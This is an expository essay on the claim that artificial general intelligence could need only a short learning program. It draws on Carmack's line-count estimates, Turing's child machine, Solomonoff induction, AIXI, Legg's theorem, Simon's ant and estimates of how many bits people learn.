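# Minimal code for artificial general intelligence: could a small learning program and a rich environment be enough?

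## What is the claim, and what counts as code?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine that could learn to do the full range of intellectual work that people do. The minimal-code claim is that such a machine needs only a short learning program. On this view, most of an adult mind's complexity comes from the physical world and from other people's language, tools and habits, so a builder has to write only the part that learns.

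John Carmack was the lead programmer of the games Doom and Quake and later chief technology officer of the virtual-reality company Oculus. In *John Carmack*, an August 2022 episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast, he said AGI would likely take "tens of thousands of lines of code, not millions of lines of code", which one person could conceivably write. He expected fewer than six missing insights, each short enough to write on the back of an envelope. He thought AGI would also need many graphics processors (GPUs, chips that do many multiplications at once), the data that everyone already has, and then a period of education. He granted that nobody could be certain about any of this. In Dallas Innovates' *Exclusive Q&A* in February 2023, he no longer said "likely". He said the code was going to be a few tens of thousands of lines, compared with 20 to 30 million for the Chrome browser, mainly because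 the human genome is small.

François Chollet, who created the ARC series of reasoning tests, reportedly puts the figure even lower, at under 10,000 lines of code working on a large knowledge base. The source is Summify's *François Chollet*, a machine-written summary of an interview, which may be inaccurate.

Carmack rejects the approach behind voice assistants such as Siri and Alexa, in which thousands of programmers add abilities one at a time. He told Dallas Innovates that this work has near-term value but does not lead to an agent that can learn any task a human can.

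### Turing's child machine

The idea is about seventy years older than Carmack's number. Turing (1950) proposed the imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass for a person by answering questions, and ended the same paper with a plan for building a machine that could win. To judge how much storage the machine would need, he started from estimates of the brain's capacity, which then ranged from 10¹⁰ to 10¹⁵ binary digits, or bits. He leaned towards the low end and supposed that most of the space was used for visual impressions. He said he would be surprised if playing the game well, at least against a blind opponent, took more than 10⁹ bits, which was half his figure for the eleventh edition of the Encyclopaedia Britannica.

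Turing wrote about a thousand digits of program a day. At that rate, sixty people working every day for fifty years would write 60 × 50 × 365 × 1,000, or about 1.1 × 10⁹ digits, just enough for the program if they discarded nothing. With weekends and holidays off, they would write about three-quarters of the digits needed. Turing remarked that a faster method seemed desirable.

His faster method was to program the mind of a child and then teach it. He reasoned that an adult mind comes from its initial state at birth, its education, and its other experience. He compared the child's brain to a new notebook: "Rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets." If the mechanism were small enough, people could program it easily. He assumed, as a first approximation, that teaching it would take about as much work as teaching a human child.

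Turing's figures of 10⁹ digits and sixty programmers are for writing out an adult mind by hand, a plan he set aside. He gave no size for the child machine and did not settle whether it should be simple. A builder could make it as simple as the general principles allowed, or could give it a complete system of logical inference from the start, in which case definitions and propositions would take up most of its store. He hoped the child's mechanism was small, but admitted that he had no very convincing positive arguments for his views.

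Turing had also built a small child machine that learned from punishments and rewards. He taught it a few things, but he thought his method was too unorthodox to call the experiment a success. If a teacher can communicate only through rewards and punishments, each one conveys at most roughly one bit. Conveying 10⁹ bits this way in twenty years would take about one and a half rewards or punishments a second, day and night. Most of what the machine learns must therefore come through a channel that carries more information, and Turing proposed a language in which the teacher could give the machine orders.

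### Terms

Human-level general intelligence is the ability to learn and do the intellectual work that people do, about as well as a competent adult, including work nobody prepared the system for. Carmack's practical version is a remote worker, a system that can do anything a person can do using only a computer. The standard applies after education, since a newborn child would also fail it. Carmack would consider the problem nearly solved much earlier, once a system could follow a television show, play a video game and learn in a recognisably human way, even at the level of a toddler with a learning disability. Engineers could then try different curricula and restore the system to an earlier state whenever a lesson went wrong.

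The learning core consists of the learning rules, initial structure and built-in goals that a system has before any experience. The environment is everything the core learns from, including the physical world, other agents, and the language, tools and records those agents have made. Most learning systems today are neural networks, programs that turn inputs into outputs through long chains of multiplications and additions. Training adjusts certain numbers in those chains, called weights, which store what the network has learned. Reward is a number that measures how well a learner is doing, and the learner tries to increase it.

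Turing asked how a machine's rules can change when it learns if they already describe completely how it will behave, whatever happens to it. He answered that the basic rules stay fixed and learning changes only lesser, temporary ones, and he suggested the United States Constitution as a parallel. In a neural network, the core procedure for adjusting the weights can stay the same throughout training while the weights change at every step. Turing also expected a learning machine's teacher to know little about what was happening inside it, as is true of people who train neural networks today.

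Lines of code are a poor unit for measuring complexity because a line can contain a lot or almost nothing. Theorists use description length, also called Kolmogorov complexity, which is the number of bits in the shortest program that produces a given object. For example, the Python command `print("01"*500000)` produces a million-character string of 01 repeated, but the command is only 18 characters, or 144 bits, long. A record of a million coin tosses is as long as that string, but it almost certainly has no such pattern, so a program that prints it must contain more or less the whole record.

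Counting shows that few objects have very short descriptions. There are 2ⁿ different strings of n bits, but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ programs that are more than ten bits shorter than that. Each program prints at most one string, so fewer than one string in a thousand has a description more than ten bits shorter than itself. There is also no general method for finding the shortest program. A working program gives an upper limit on the description length, but a shorter one may exist.

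Carmack's estimate is small when converted to bits. Thirty thousand lines of forty characters, at eight bits a character, come to about 10⁷ bits, and ordinary compression would make that several times smaller. Turing thought a store of 10⁷ bits was practicable with the techniques of 1950. By the same conversion, the 10⁹-bit adult program that he did not want to write by hand would be about three million lines, far fewer than Chrome has. Software companies have since written larger programs, so the amount of typing cannot be the whole reason nobody has written an adult mind by hand. Either Turing's estimate of 10⁹ bits was far too low or people do not know what to write, and quite possibly both.

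### What goes into the count

A trained mind is the output of a core and its experience. That gives an upper limit on its complexity:

description length of the trained mind ≤ core + experience + random choices made in training + a small constant

The limit holds because anyone with the core, a full record of its experience and the random numbers it used could rerun the training and get the same mind. Under this limit, a core of 10⁷ bits that has taken in 10¹² bits of experience can become a mind far more complex than itself, but almost all of the added complexity must have come from the experience.

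A program's file size can be much larger than its description length. A chess program that learns only by playing against itself may have many megabytes of weights, but its description length is small because the learning code, the rules of chess and the starting number for its random-number generator are enough to recreate them all. The weights store the results of a long computation. Compute can therefore substitute for data when the environment has short rules, as chess does, but a mind cannot learn French or the layout of a city this way.

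The table sets the sizes side by side, with source code converted at forty characters a line.

| Object | Approximate size in bits |
|---|---|
| Core of under 10,000 lines (Chollet, according to Summify) | up to 3 × 10⁶ |
| Core of 30,000 lines (within Carmack's range) | 10⁷ |
| Machine able to play the imitation game (Turing) | 10⁹ |
| Chrome browser, 20 to 30 million lines (Carmack's figure) | 6 × 10⁹ to 10¹⁰ |
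| Weights of GPT-3, a language model of 2020, at 16 bits each | 3 × 10¹² |
| Storage of the human brain, as estimated by 1950 | 10¹⁰ to 10¹⁵ |

How small the core looks depends on what the count leaves out, and the usual complaint is that it leaves out libraries. In the mailing-list thread that began with *The code for AGI will be simple* (Clark, 2022), Telmo Menezes replied that a few lines of modern Python rely on decades of other programmers' work, and asked how many lines the Linux kernel has (tens of millions). Carmack concedes part of this, telling Dallas Innovates that the programs behind systems like GPT-3 have short core logic but sit on a big framework of supporting software.

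The complaint is sound against a count in lines. Any task takes only a short program in a language with a built-in command for it, and description length also depends on the choice of language. Switching languages adds at most the length of a translator between them, which is trivial beside a terabyte of weights but may be larger than the whole of a 10⁷-bit core. However, most of an operating system deals with disks, printers, networks and permissions, which have no bearing on learning. A fair count adds only the routines that the core calls, written out for some simple standard machine. This raises Carmack's number, perhaps by a good deal, but doesn't include the Linux kernel.

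Hardware can stay out of the code count for similar reasons, and belongs with computation instead. A modern GPU's design is intricate because that makes it faster. A much simpler processor with enough memory could run the same program and get the same result, only far more slowly, so the chip adds no knowledge to the program.

Training data make the largest difference to the total, which can grow a hundred thousand times or more if they are included. Whether to include them has to depend on where they came from rather than what they are made of, because in a computer, as Turing noted, mechanism and writing are almost the same thing. A workable rule, based on his assumption of equal schooling, is to leave out whatever a human child would also get from the world and from teachers, and to count anything that engineers had to prepare specially for the machine. Under this rule, Chollet's large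 knowledge base is environment if the system builds it from experience and code if people write it by hand.

The rule matters for Gato, a DeepMind model that Carmack discussed on the Lex Fridman Podcast. Gato was one network that played the Atari games and did many other things. But it learned the games from other learning programs that had already mastered them, and each of those had a reward function that somebody had coded by hand for that game. A count that includes only Gato's own program leaves out those other programs.

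Reward design can add a lot of code to a core, and this is easy to overlook. Goals that are present from the start are part of the core by definition, while a teacher's praise is part of the environment. But if engineers write a new reward for every new task, the core keeps growing. At a hundred lines each, a thousand tasks would need 100,000 lines, several times Carmack's estimate. A claim about a small core therefore needs one fixed set of goals that works for every task. Carmack does not have one. He suspects that the master reward, which would govern all the task-specific rewards, may be among the half-dozen missing insights. He also pointed out that success in some work, such as contributing to a strategy meeting, is too unclear to measure precisely.

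The harness is ordinary software around a trained model that manages its memory, its tools and its repeated attempts at a problem. Any part that people wrote in advance counts as core, even if it only does routine work, because it existed before the system had any experience. Any part the system wrote for itself is a product of learning, like the weights. Leaving a hand-written harness out of the count is most misleading when the model cannot do without it, for instance when the harness provides the only memory that lasts from one day to the next.

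### Three claims in one

People who say that AGI needs little code may mean that a small core exists, that people can find it, or that it would work with computers they can afford and experience they can obtain. They often make these claims together, but an argument for one may not support the others.

The most modest claim is that a small core can exist. Carmack's argument from the genome applies directly only to this claim. If something small enough to fit in our DNA grows into a brain that can learn what people learn, then a small core is possible, even if nobody ever writes one.

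Even a short program can take a long time to discover. There are 2 to the power of ten million different programs of 10⁷ bits, a number about three million digits long, so nobody will find the right one by trying them all. Turing expected to need more than one attempt to make a good child machine. He imagined an experimenter who builds one, teaches it, sees how well it learns and then tries another. This resembles natural selection but is faster, because a person who can trace a weakness to its cause can usually think of a change to fix it. Carmack suspects that the literature already contains clear antecedents of every remaining step. In early 2023 he put the chance of clear signs of AGI at perhaps 60% by 2030 and 95% by 2050, but gave himself only a couple of per cent chance of achieving it. These are one programmer's guesses, and they are no more reliable because the code is short.

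Turing thought faster machines were probably unnecessary, since their parts already worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells. In 2022, Carmack guessed that a human-level system would need thousands of GPUs and might cost $1,000 an hour at first, and that another thousandfold improvement over the following couple of decades would bring that down to $1. He is more confident that simulated worlds can supply much of the experience that the real world does, and that tying a learner to a physical body, at the speed of physical events, is an enormous handicap.

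Even if a small core exists and people know what it is, they may not be able to use it. For example, a program that tests every possible strategy in order of length takes very little code, but no computer that people could build would get far down the list.

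## Can a very short program be generally intelligent in principle?

With unlimited computing time, a program much shorter than Carmack's could do at least as well as any agent of a given size and speed, subject to one condition about proofs. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter showed this in the early 2000s, building on a theory of prediction that Ray Solomonoff published in 1964. Neither method is usable in practice, but they show how short a program can be when its running time doesn't matter.

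### Solomonoff induction

Solomonoff's learner sees a string of binary digits and has to predict the next one. It starts with every program and gives each a weight of 2 to the power of minus its length in bits, so each extra bit halves the weight. It throws out every program whose output disagrees with the digits seen so far. It then calculates the probability that the next digit is a 1 as the share of the remaining weight that belongs to programs printing a 1 next. After each new digit, it throws out more programs and recalculates the shares.

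A program's weight is the probability that fair coin tosses would produce its bits in order. No program is allowed to be the beginning of another, which keeps the total weight from exceeding 1.

Suppose there were only three programs, with lengths made up for the example:

| Program | Length | Weight | Weight relative to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: print 0 for ever | 7 bits | 1/128 | 128 |
| B: print 01 over and over | 10 bits | 1/1,024 | 16 |
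| C: print 01 three times, then 1 for ever | 14 bits | 1/16,384 | 1 |

All three print a 0 first. For the second digit, A prints 0 while B and C print 1, so the learner assigns a probability of 17/145, or about 12%, to a 1. If the digit is a 1, A is ruled out and B has 16/17 of the remaining weight. B and C then agree through the sixth digit. For the seventh, the learner assigns a probability of 94% to B's 0 and 6% to C's 1. If the digit is a 1, only C remains, so a single digit can erase the advantage a program gets from being short.

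The full method uses infinitely many programs. Solomonoff proved that its predictions converge on the true probabilities whenever some program can compute those probabilities. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, gives the limit on its errors:

total expected squared error ≤ ½ × ln 2 × K + a constant

K is the description length of the process that generates the digits. If K is 10⁷ bits, the expected total squared error stays below about 3.5 million (leaving out the constant), even over an endless series of predictions. The expected number of predictions that are off by ten percentage points or more is therefore at most about 350 million. The learner needs no facts about the world in advance, but the limit on its errors rises with the world's complexity.

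No computer can run the method exactly. Some programs run forever without printing another digit, and there is no general way to tell them from slow ones, so the exact sum of the weights can't be computed. A computer can only approach the right answer from one side, with no way to tell how close it is.

### AIXI

Hutter extended the method from prediction to action. His ideal agent, AIXI, takes an action at each step, receives an observation and a reward, and tries to collect as much reward as possible by the end of its life. As he points out in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012), the whole definition fits on one line. In slightly simplified notation, the action at step k is:

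aₖ = arg max(aₖ) Σ(xₖ) … max(aₘ) Σ(xₘ) [rₖ + … + rₘ] × Σ(q) 2^(−ℓ(q))

The formula is easiest to read from the right:

- q is a program that could be the environment. It takes in the agent's actions and prints what the agent perceives. The last sum includes only programs that reproduce everything that has happened so far and then continue with the particular future being weighed up.
- ℓ(q) is the length of q, so 2^(−ℓ(q)) is Solomonoff's weight.
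- The square bracket adds up the rewards from the present step k to the last step m.
- Each x is a percept, made up of an observation and a reward r. Each Σ over x averages over what the environment might do next.
- Each max picks the best action at that point, and the sums and maxima alternate up to step m. The arg max at the front gives the action itself, where a plain max would give only its value.

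The formula contains nothing about physics, language or chess. Its only adjustable settings are m and the machine on which the programs q run.

AIXI's guarantees are weaker than those for pure prediction, because an action can do permanent damage. Hutter gives an example with two possible worlds. In one, a first action of 0 leads to heaven, with a reward at every later step, and a first action of 1 leads to hell, with none. In the other, the results are swapped. No agent can be sure of choosing well in both. A robot has the same problem with its battery, because it may work perfectly until the battery is flat and then never get another chance to learn. Hutter concludes that a robot in the real world needs some built-in abilities to survive. Animals have reflexes, and human children also have years of protection by adults, which comes from the environment and so needs no code in the core.

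Hutter also argued that AIXI is the most intelligent unbiased agent possible, partly by showing that no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. In 2015 he and Jan Leike showed that any agent can pass this test, and that the result of a stricter version depends on the choice of universal machine. A bad choice of machine amounts to a bad prior. The choice of language can therefore affect how well the agent behaves, as well as how long its code is.

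Hutter expects any model of the human mind to be messy, but he says that ideal rational behaviour has a short definition. He compares this definition to the map z → z² + c, which generates endlessly detailed fractals.

### The cost of trying everything

AIXI itself cannot run on any computer, so Hutter designed a version that can. AIXItl has a limit l on the length of the programs it considers and a limit t on their computing time per step. Each of these programs is a complete agent that proposes an action and estimates the reward it will get. AIXItl works as follows:

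1. It writes out every possible proof up to some fixed length and keeps the programs that it can prove never overestimate their own reward.
2. It drops any program longer than l.
3. At each step it runs all the remaining programs for time t and takes the action proposed by the one with the highest estimate.

Hutter proved that, judged by these estimates, AIXItl is at least as good as any agent that is within the two limits and has such a proof. So if some 10⁷-bit program within the limits has human-level intelligence and such a proof, AIXItl would match it. AIXItl's code consists of a fixed part, which checks proofs and runs the search, and the values of the limits. Limits of 10⁷ bits for program length, 10²⁰ operations per step and 10⁸ bits for proof length take little more than a hundred bits to write down.

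Each step takes about 2^l × t time. Set-up before the first step takes roughly 2 to the power of the proof length, which is larger still because a proof about a program is normally longer than the program.

Leonid Levin's universal search, published in 1973, has the same problem in a simpler form. It applies to problems whose answers are easy to check, such as finding the factors of a number. As Hutter (2002) describes it in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, the search runs all programs side by side, gives each one a 2^-l share of the time, where l is its length in bits, and checks every answer. A 10-bit program gets 1/1,024 of the time, so if it could solve the problem in one second running alone, Levin's search solves it within about 1,024 seconds. Chedid (2017) restates the general bound in *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems*: the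 search takes at most 2^l times as long as the best program, of length l, needs to find and check its answer.

This is tolerable for ten bits. The next table is based on a hypothetical computer that tries 10¹⁸ programs a second. That rate is generous, because the fastest supercomputers perform roughly that many individual arithmetic operations a second.

| Program length | Number of programs | Time to try each one once |
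|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 10¹² | a millionth of a second |
| 80 bits | 10²⁴ | two weeks |
| 100 bits | 10³⁰ | 40,000 years |
| 144 bits | 2 × 10⁴³ | 50 million times the age of the universe |
| 10⁷ bits (Carmack's estimate) | a number of three million digits | a number of years with about three million digits |

The 144-bit row gives the length of `print("01"*500000)`, the one-line Python command used earlier to illustrate description length. A more compact language would shorten the command. A computer a thousand times faster would get only ten bits further down the list.

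Hutter's 2002 algorithm removes the multiplying factor. It searches for proofs that one program does the same job as another within a certain time, and spends most of its computing time on the fastest program it has found so far. For large enough problems, it takes only about five times as long as the fastest program with such a proof. But it also needs extra steps, and their number, though it doesn't depend on the problem's size, again grows as 2 to the power of the proof length. For a 1,000-bit proof, it needs around 10³⁰⁹ extra steps.

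Some approximations of AIXI need less computation. According to Hutter, one of them learned tic-tac-toe, Pac-Man and a simplified form of poker by trial and error, without being told the rules. It did so by giving up most of AIXI's generality. Franz (2015), in *Artificial general intelligence through recursive data compression and grounded reasoning*, notes that the program looks only for patterns in which the next digit depends on a limited number of recent ones, and doubts that the approach extends much further.

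### Legg's theorem

Solomonoff's method is short and universal, but no computer can run it. Shane Legg's *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006) proved that no predictor that can run is both short and universal. In his definition, a predictor learns a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes. A predictor that can learn every computable sequence with a description of up to n bits must itself be at least about n bits long.

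The proof starts with any predictor and builds a sequence by running the predictor at each step and writing down the opposite of what it predicts. The predictor gets every digit of this sequence wrong. The program that generates the sequence is just the predictor plus a short instruction to flip its output, so every predictor fails completely on some sequence of about its own complexity. Randomising the predictions does not help, because the sequence can use whichever digit the predictor gives the lower probability. Legg also showed that the limit is nearly exact, since a predictor only slightly longer than n bits can learn all sequences of complexity up to n bits.

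The theorem weakens the minimal-code claim less than it appears to, because it is about learning every sequence up to a certain complexity. A short predictor can still learn many sequences far more complex than itself. Legg's simplest example always predicts 0, so it learns any sequence that eventually becomes all zeros, however complicated the beginning. A slightly better predictor that looks for repetition can learn a block of a million random digits repeated forever. The block isn't in its code, because the predictor copies it from the data into memory. In the same way, a small core can take in a language or the layout of a city. The theorem constrains what the predictor must contain before it sees any data, but doesn't limit how much it can contain afterwards.

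The sequences that no short predictor can learn are also extremely hard to compute. Legg gives one fixed, short predictor that learns every sequence whose nth digit some program can produce in fewer than 2ⁿ steps once n is large enough. That covers practically any sequence a real computer could generate. After n digits, the predictor runs every program of up to n bits for 2ⁿ⁺¹ steps each and predicts the next digit using the first program whose output matches the digits so far. After only 50 digits, this already takes about 10³⁰ steps.

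Legg points out that the same argument works when computing time is limited. For any learner with a fixed amount of computing time, there is a sequence that takes slightly longer to generate and that the learner predicts wrongly every time. In the same way, a rock-paper-scissors player always loses to an opponent who has a copy of the player's brain and time to run it. People can't predict every sequence either. For example, nobody can look at the output of a good encryption program and predict what comes next, even though the program is short. A machine can be as general as a person without learning every sequence of 10⁷ bits, so Legg's theorem does not set a minimum size for human-level intelligence.

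Legg proved a result that makes a powerful core harder to find by pure mathematics. Nobody can prove that a predictor learns every sequence up to a given complexity once that complexity passes a threshold, even if the predictor does learn them all. He put the threshold at around 1,000 bits for reasonable choices of logic and machine, far below Carmack's 10⁷ bits. He expected that very general predictors would come to be developed mainly by experiment.

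### No free lunch

Another theorem seems to rule out general learners of any size. In 1996 David Wolpert proved a no-free-lunch theorem for learning from examples, which shows that, averaged over all possible yes-or-no problems, every learner is right on exactly half of the cases it has not seen. Suppose there are ten cases and the learner has seen the answers to nine. Two of the possible lists of ten answers match those nine, one ending in yes and the other in no. Whatever the learner guesses for the tenth case, it is right for one list and wrong for the other. People often conclude that each kind of problem needs its own specially designed learner, in which case a general system would need a lot of code.

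Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, reply that the theorem averages over the wrong problems. Nearly all possible lists of answers are random noise, which no program can compress or learn from. Real data are highly compressible, and data from unrelated fields share much of the same structure. A learner that prefers simple explanations can therefore do well in many fields.

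To test this, they turned each row of tables of data on subjects such as airline delays and ad clicks into a small image, then used the images to train networks designed for photographs. The networks predicted well even though the images had no spatial pattern for them to use. They also gave GPT-3 number sequences generated by short arithmetic formulas, such as 0, 3, 8, 15, and found that the probability it assigned to a sequence fell exponentially as the shortest formula for that sequence got longer. Untrained GPT-2 networks with random weights also produced simple, repetitive sequences far more often than chance would. So although GPT-3 might have picked up some of its preference for simplicity from its training text, at least some of the preference is part of the core.

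Goldblum and colleagues also calculated how much data a machine needs to choose its own learning method. If it picks the best of 100 million models by testing them on 20,000 examples, there is a more than 99% probability that the chosen model's error on new data will be within 3.4 percentage points of its error in the test. The number of examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of models, so choosing automatically requires little data, though testing 100 million models takes a lot of computation.

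The reply refutes the no-free-lunch argument against a small core, but it does not show that a preference for simplicity is enough for human-level intelligence. A simple rule can also be hard to find. Hutter's example is a message encrypted with RSA, a standard method whose security relies on the difficulty of factoring large numbers. AIXI would need hardly any data to learn to decrypt it, because a short program can find the factors and use them to decrypt the message, but that program would take far too long to run on a real computer.

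### Code, computation and experience

*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) defines epiplexity as the amount of structure a learner with limited computation can extract from data. It is measured as the number of bits in the model that, within the computing limit, gives the shortest total description of the data. That total also includes the bits that describe the model's remaining errors, which count as noise. Well-encrypted data has almost no epiplexity because it looks random to any learner within the computing limit.

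A learner with limited computing power may need to know more than the rules of its world contain. Conway's Game of Life is a grid of cells that switch on and off by a few simple rules. A learner with unlimited computing power could predict everything by simulating those rules. A learner without enough power for the simulation has to learn about the objects that emerge, such as gliders, which are small patterns that travel across the grid, and what happens when they meet. Description length alone would imply that a chess program that learned by self-play, such as DeepMind's AlphaZero, has learned almost nothing. Finzi and colleagues reject that conclusion, but they caution that high epiplexity does not guarantee that what a model has learned will be useful for a particular new task.

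A longer program can sometimes do the same job in less time, and Levin proposed a way to score this tradeoff. As Franz explains, Levin complexity is the length of a program plus the logarithm of its running time, so an extra bit of code is worthwhile if it at least halves the time. A 1,000-bit program that takes 2⁸⁰ steps scores 1,080. A 1,030-bit program that does the same job in 2⁴⁰ steps is better because it has a lower score of 1,070.

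Code can also replace experience. In Solomonoff's error limit, K is smaller if the learner already has relevant knowledge. Knowledge that cuts the remaining description of the world from 10⁷ bits to 10⁶ lowers the limit on errors by a factor of ten, whether it was built in or came from a textbook in the learner's first lesson. Hutter admits that this blurs the line between programming and training, and that it would be cheating to feed special-purpose algorithms into AIXI as its first input and then claim that it had none.

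Self-play uses computation in place of outside experience, but extra experience often can't make up for too little computation. For example, a million more messages encrypted with the same RSA key would not make the key any easier to crack.

Hutter thinks that a practical system would need more code than his theory does. To reduce the computation, he would build in special-purpose algorithms, probably many of them, mostly to simplify sensory input and action output. He also allows that evolution may have stored in our genes the results of a computation too long to repeat. Carmack's 10⁷ bits is in effect a guess at how much code it takes to reduce the computation from something like 2^l to what a few thousand GPUs can handle, and none of these theorems gives that number.

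## How much of human intelligence comes from the environment?

The theorems don't establish how large a practical core has to be, but people are a working example of general intelligence. Adults can speak, count and plan a journey, none of which a newborn can do, and psychologists can try to work out how much of that difference came from the environment.

### Simon's ant

In *The Sciences of the Artificial*, a book that began as lectures in 1968, Herbert Simon (1996), one of the founders of AI research, describes an ant walking home across a beach. Drawn on paper, the ant's path is irregular and hard to describe. But the ant knows only roughly where home is, and it deals with each pebble and slope when it gets there. Simon concluded that the path is complex because the beach is complex. He expected much the same route from another small creature with the same home, or from a robot with an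 ant's size and senses and a few rules, such as climbing steep slopes at an angle and going around anything it can't climb.

He then replaced "ant" with "human being", writing that "human beings, viewed as behaving systems, are quite simple" and that the apparent complexity of their behaviour over time mostly reflects the complexity of their surroundings.

Simon hedged this claim in two ways. He limited it to thinking and left out "glands and viscera", although he believed it was true of the whole person. He also treated a person's stored memories more as part of the environment the person adapts to than as part of the person. The second hedge is much larger, because it counts everything an adult has learned as part of the environment.

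Simon's main example was a puzzle:

```
  DONALD
+ GERALD
--------
  ROBERT        D = 5
```

Each letter stands for a different digit, and the solver has to find the digits that make the sum correct. With D given, there are 362,880 ways to assign the other nine digits. At one a minute, trying them all would take about three years of forty-hour weeks.

A solver can instead assign digits one letter at a time from the right and give up on each attempt at the first contradiction. This reduces the search to 68 branches, which Simon thought would take about ten minutes with pencil and paper. A better method is to look for the column that gives away the most, which removes nearly all the guessing:

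1. In the right-hand column, 5 + 5 = 10, so T is 0 and 1 carries to the next column.
2. That column adds L + L + 1, so R is odd. On the far left, 5 + G makes R, so R is more than 5 and must be 7 or 9.
3. The second column from the left adds E to O and gets O again, which is possible only if E is 0 or 9. T is already 0, so E is 9 and R is 7.
4. A + A has to end in 9, an odd digit, so 1 must have carried in and A is 4. To produce that carry, L + L + 1 must be 17, so L is 8.
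5. The O column carries 1, so 5 + G + 1 = 7 and G is 1. The digits 2, 3 and 6 are left for N, B and O. N + 7 has to end in B, so N is 6, B is 3 and O is 2.

When someone adds 526,485 and 197,485 to get 723,970, the structure of the sum determines the steps once they have chosen a strategy. An observer could work out which strategy they used, and their mistakes would reveal a little about their memory and speed, but almost nothing about their nerve cells. The strategies are also learned, and people who are more comfortable with mathematics use better ones. Simon therefore thought that much of what psychologists discover in such experiments is really sociology, because it shows what people pick up by growing up in a particular society.

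He allowed only a few fixed inner limits:

- People carry out the steps of a problem one after another, and simple arithmetic steps take on the order of seconds.
- Short-term memory holds about seven chunks, or only two if something interrupts. A chunk is the largest unit that is already familiar, so CAT is one chunk to an English reader, while QUV is three.
- Moving a chunk into long-term memory takes about eight seconds. Long-term memory itself is practically unlimited.
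- Memory stores things as short lists, which can themselves contain lists.

Simon claimed only that the times were constant to within about a factor of two. His most persuasive evidence that expertise is mostly stored experience came from the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot, who showed chess players a position from a real game for about five seconds and then asked them to rebuild it. Masters replaced 20 to 24 pieces almost without error, while weak players could place hardly any. When the pieces were arranged at random, the masters did only slightly better than the weak players. The masters had seen thousands of games and could take in familiar groups of pieces as single chunks, but their eyesight and general memory were no better than the weak players'.

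### Is the claim true by definition?

Simon's claim that people are simple can be tested even if everything a person has learned counts as environment, as in his second hedge. Learned complexity then can't be evidence against the claim, but a large remainder after removing memory could be. Experiments might have shown that people need separate inborn procedures for sums, chess and word lists, each with its own limits. Simon instead found roughly the same few limits in all these tasks.

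The line between thinker and environment can also be drawn elsewhere. *Models of Environment* (2016) notes that the ant became a standard example for supporters of the extended mind, the view that a notebook or calculator can be part of its owner's mind. Simon counts memory as part of the environment, while they count the notebook as part of the mind. Neither choice changes the total amount of information. For someone who wants to build a thinker, the useful line is the one around the learning core.

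Even so, memory also depends on how the learner processes experience. The games a chess master has watched supply the content, but the master has to find the groups of pieces that matter. A video camera could record all the same games and never learn to play. A mathematician who proves a new theorem also gains knowledge that nobody told her. The new part came from computation, as it does when a chess program learns by playing against itself.

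A bigger problem for the minimal-code claim is that a complicated machine can produce simple behaviour. Simon acknowledged that ants are complex at the level of cells and molecules, but said those details may hardly affect how they cross a beach. Ignoring those details is fine for predicting the path, but a person building an ant has to write whatever lets it recognise a slope, keep its balance and move six legs. Simon's rule about climbing at an angle assumes all of these abilities. The puzzle, too, starts after the solver's eyes and brain have found the letters on the page. Machinery that works well leaves little trace in behaviour, so Simon's experiments provide more evidence about how few inner limits affect people's performance on puzzles than about how long the program behind that performance must be.

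His examples (sums, word lists and chess) also have a small set of symbols and definite rules, and somebody has already decided what is relevant. Much of ordinary intelligence consists of working out what is relevant.

A gull, a crab and a dog would also leave different tracks from an ant's on the same beach, even if they all lived in the same spot. By comparing the ant with "another small creature" that has the same home, Simon already fixes the animal's size and goal. The beach explains why the ant turns left at a particular pebble, but only the ant's body and built-in rules explain why it walks round pebbles instead of flying over them.

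Forss, Willems and colleagues (2016), in *Cognitive differences between orang-utan species*, compared two closely related apes. Sumatran orang-utans are more sociable in the wild than Bornean ones. In similar zoo surroundings, the Sumatrans solved problems better, explored more cautiously and were better at holding back a first impulse. Forss and colleagues call the difference innate, but that conclusion depends on the zoos having treated both species alike.

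If they are right, the two species have different cores, but the result doesn't show how long either core is. Changing one number in a program can change everything it does, and a slightly more cautious temperament might lead an ape to learn much more over its lifetime. So the gull and the orang-utans are evidence that the core matters, but it could still be short.

### How many bits does a lifetime supply?

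Landauer (1986), in *How Much Do People Remember?*, estimated that a normal adult has about 10⁹ bits of learned information in long-term memory. Merkle (1988), in *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?*, explains the method. Landauer gathered experiments in which people read text, looked at pictures or listened to words, music and nonsense syllables. Minutes or days later, they took multiple-choice or other tests sensitive enough to detect vague memories. People who had never seen the material often took the same tests, and their scores showed how many correct answers came from guessing. Landauer converted the difference in scores to bits, divided it by the time spent studying, and got close to two bits a second for every kind of material.

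At that rate, someone awake for sixteen hours a day would take in about 3 × 10⁹ bits in seventy years, before any forgetting. Simon's eight seconds per chunk gives a similar rate if we assume a person knows about 65,000 chunks. Picking out one of them then takes 16 bits, and 16 bits every eight seconds is two bits a second. The number of chunks is a guess, so this is only a rough check.

Landauer's total happens to equal Turing's guess for a machine that could play the imitation game. It leaves out some kinds of learning, such as Merkle's example of riding a bicycle. *Information Compression, Multiple Alignment, and the Representation and Processing of Knowledge* estimates a higher figure by using the Encyclopaedia Britannica as a stand-in for what an average person knows. It assumes that the everyday facts missing from the encyclopaedia roughly balance the facts in it that the person doesn't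 know. The compressed encyclopaedia fits on two CDs, which hold about 10¹⁰ bits.

For language alone there is a more detailed estimate. Mollica and Piantadosi (2019), in *Humans store about 1.5 megabytes of information during language acquisition*, added up what an adult English speaker has to have learned:

| Part of the language | How they calculated it | Best guess (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Speech sounds | 50 sounds × 15 bits | 750 |
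| Forms of words | 40,000 words and idioms × 10 bits | 400,000 |
| Meanings of words | 40,000 × 300 dimensions × 1 bit | 12,000,000 |
| How common words are | 40,000 × 2 bits | 80,000 |
| Syntax | 111 sentences with different structures | 697 |
| Total | | about 12.5 million |

For word meanings, they imagined a space with 300 dimensions and estimated how much information it takes to narrow the whole space down to the small region that one word covers. For word frequency, they asked 251 people which of two words was more common. The participants were right 76.6% of the time, about as often as if they had sorted all words into four frequency groups, which takes two bits per word. For syntax, they counted the ways to group a sentence's words into nested pairs. An eleven-word sentence has 16,796 possible groupings, so identifying the right one takes 14 bits.

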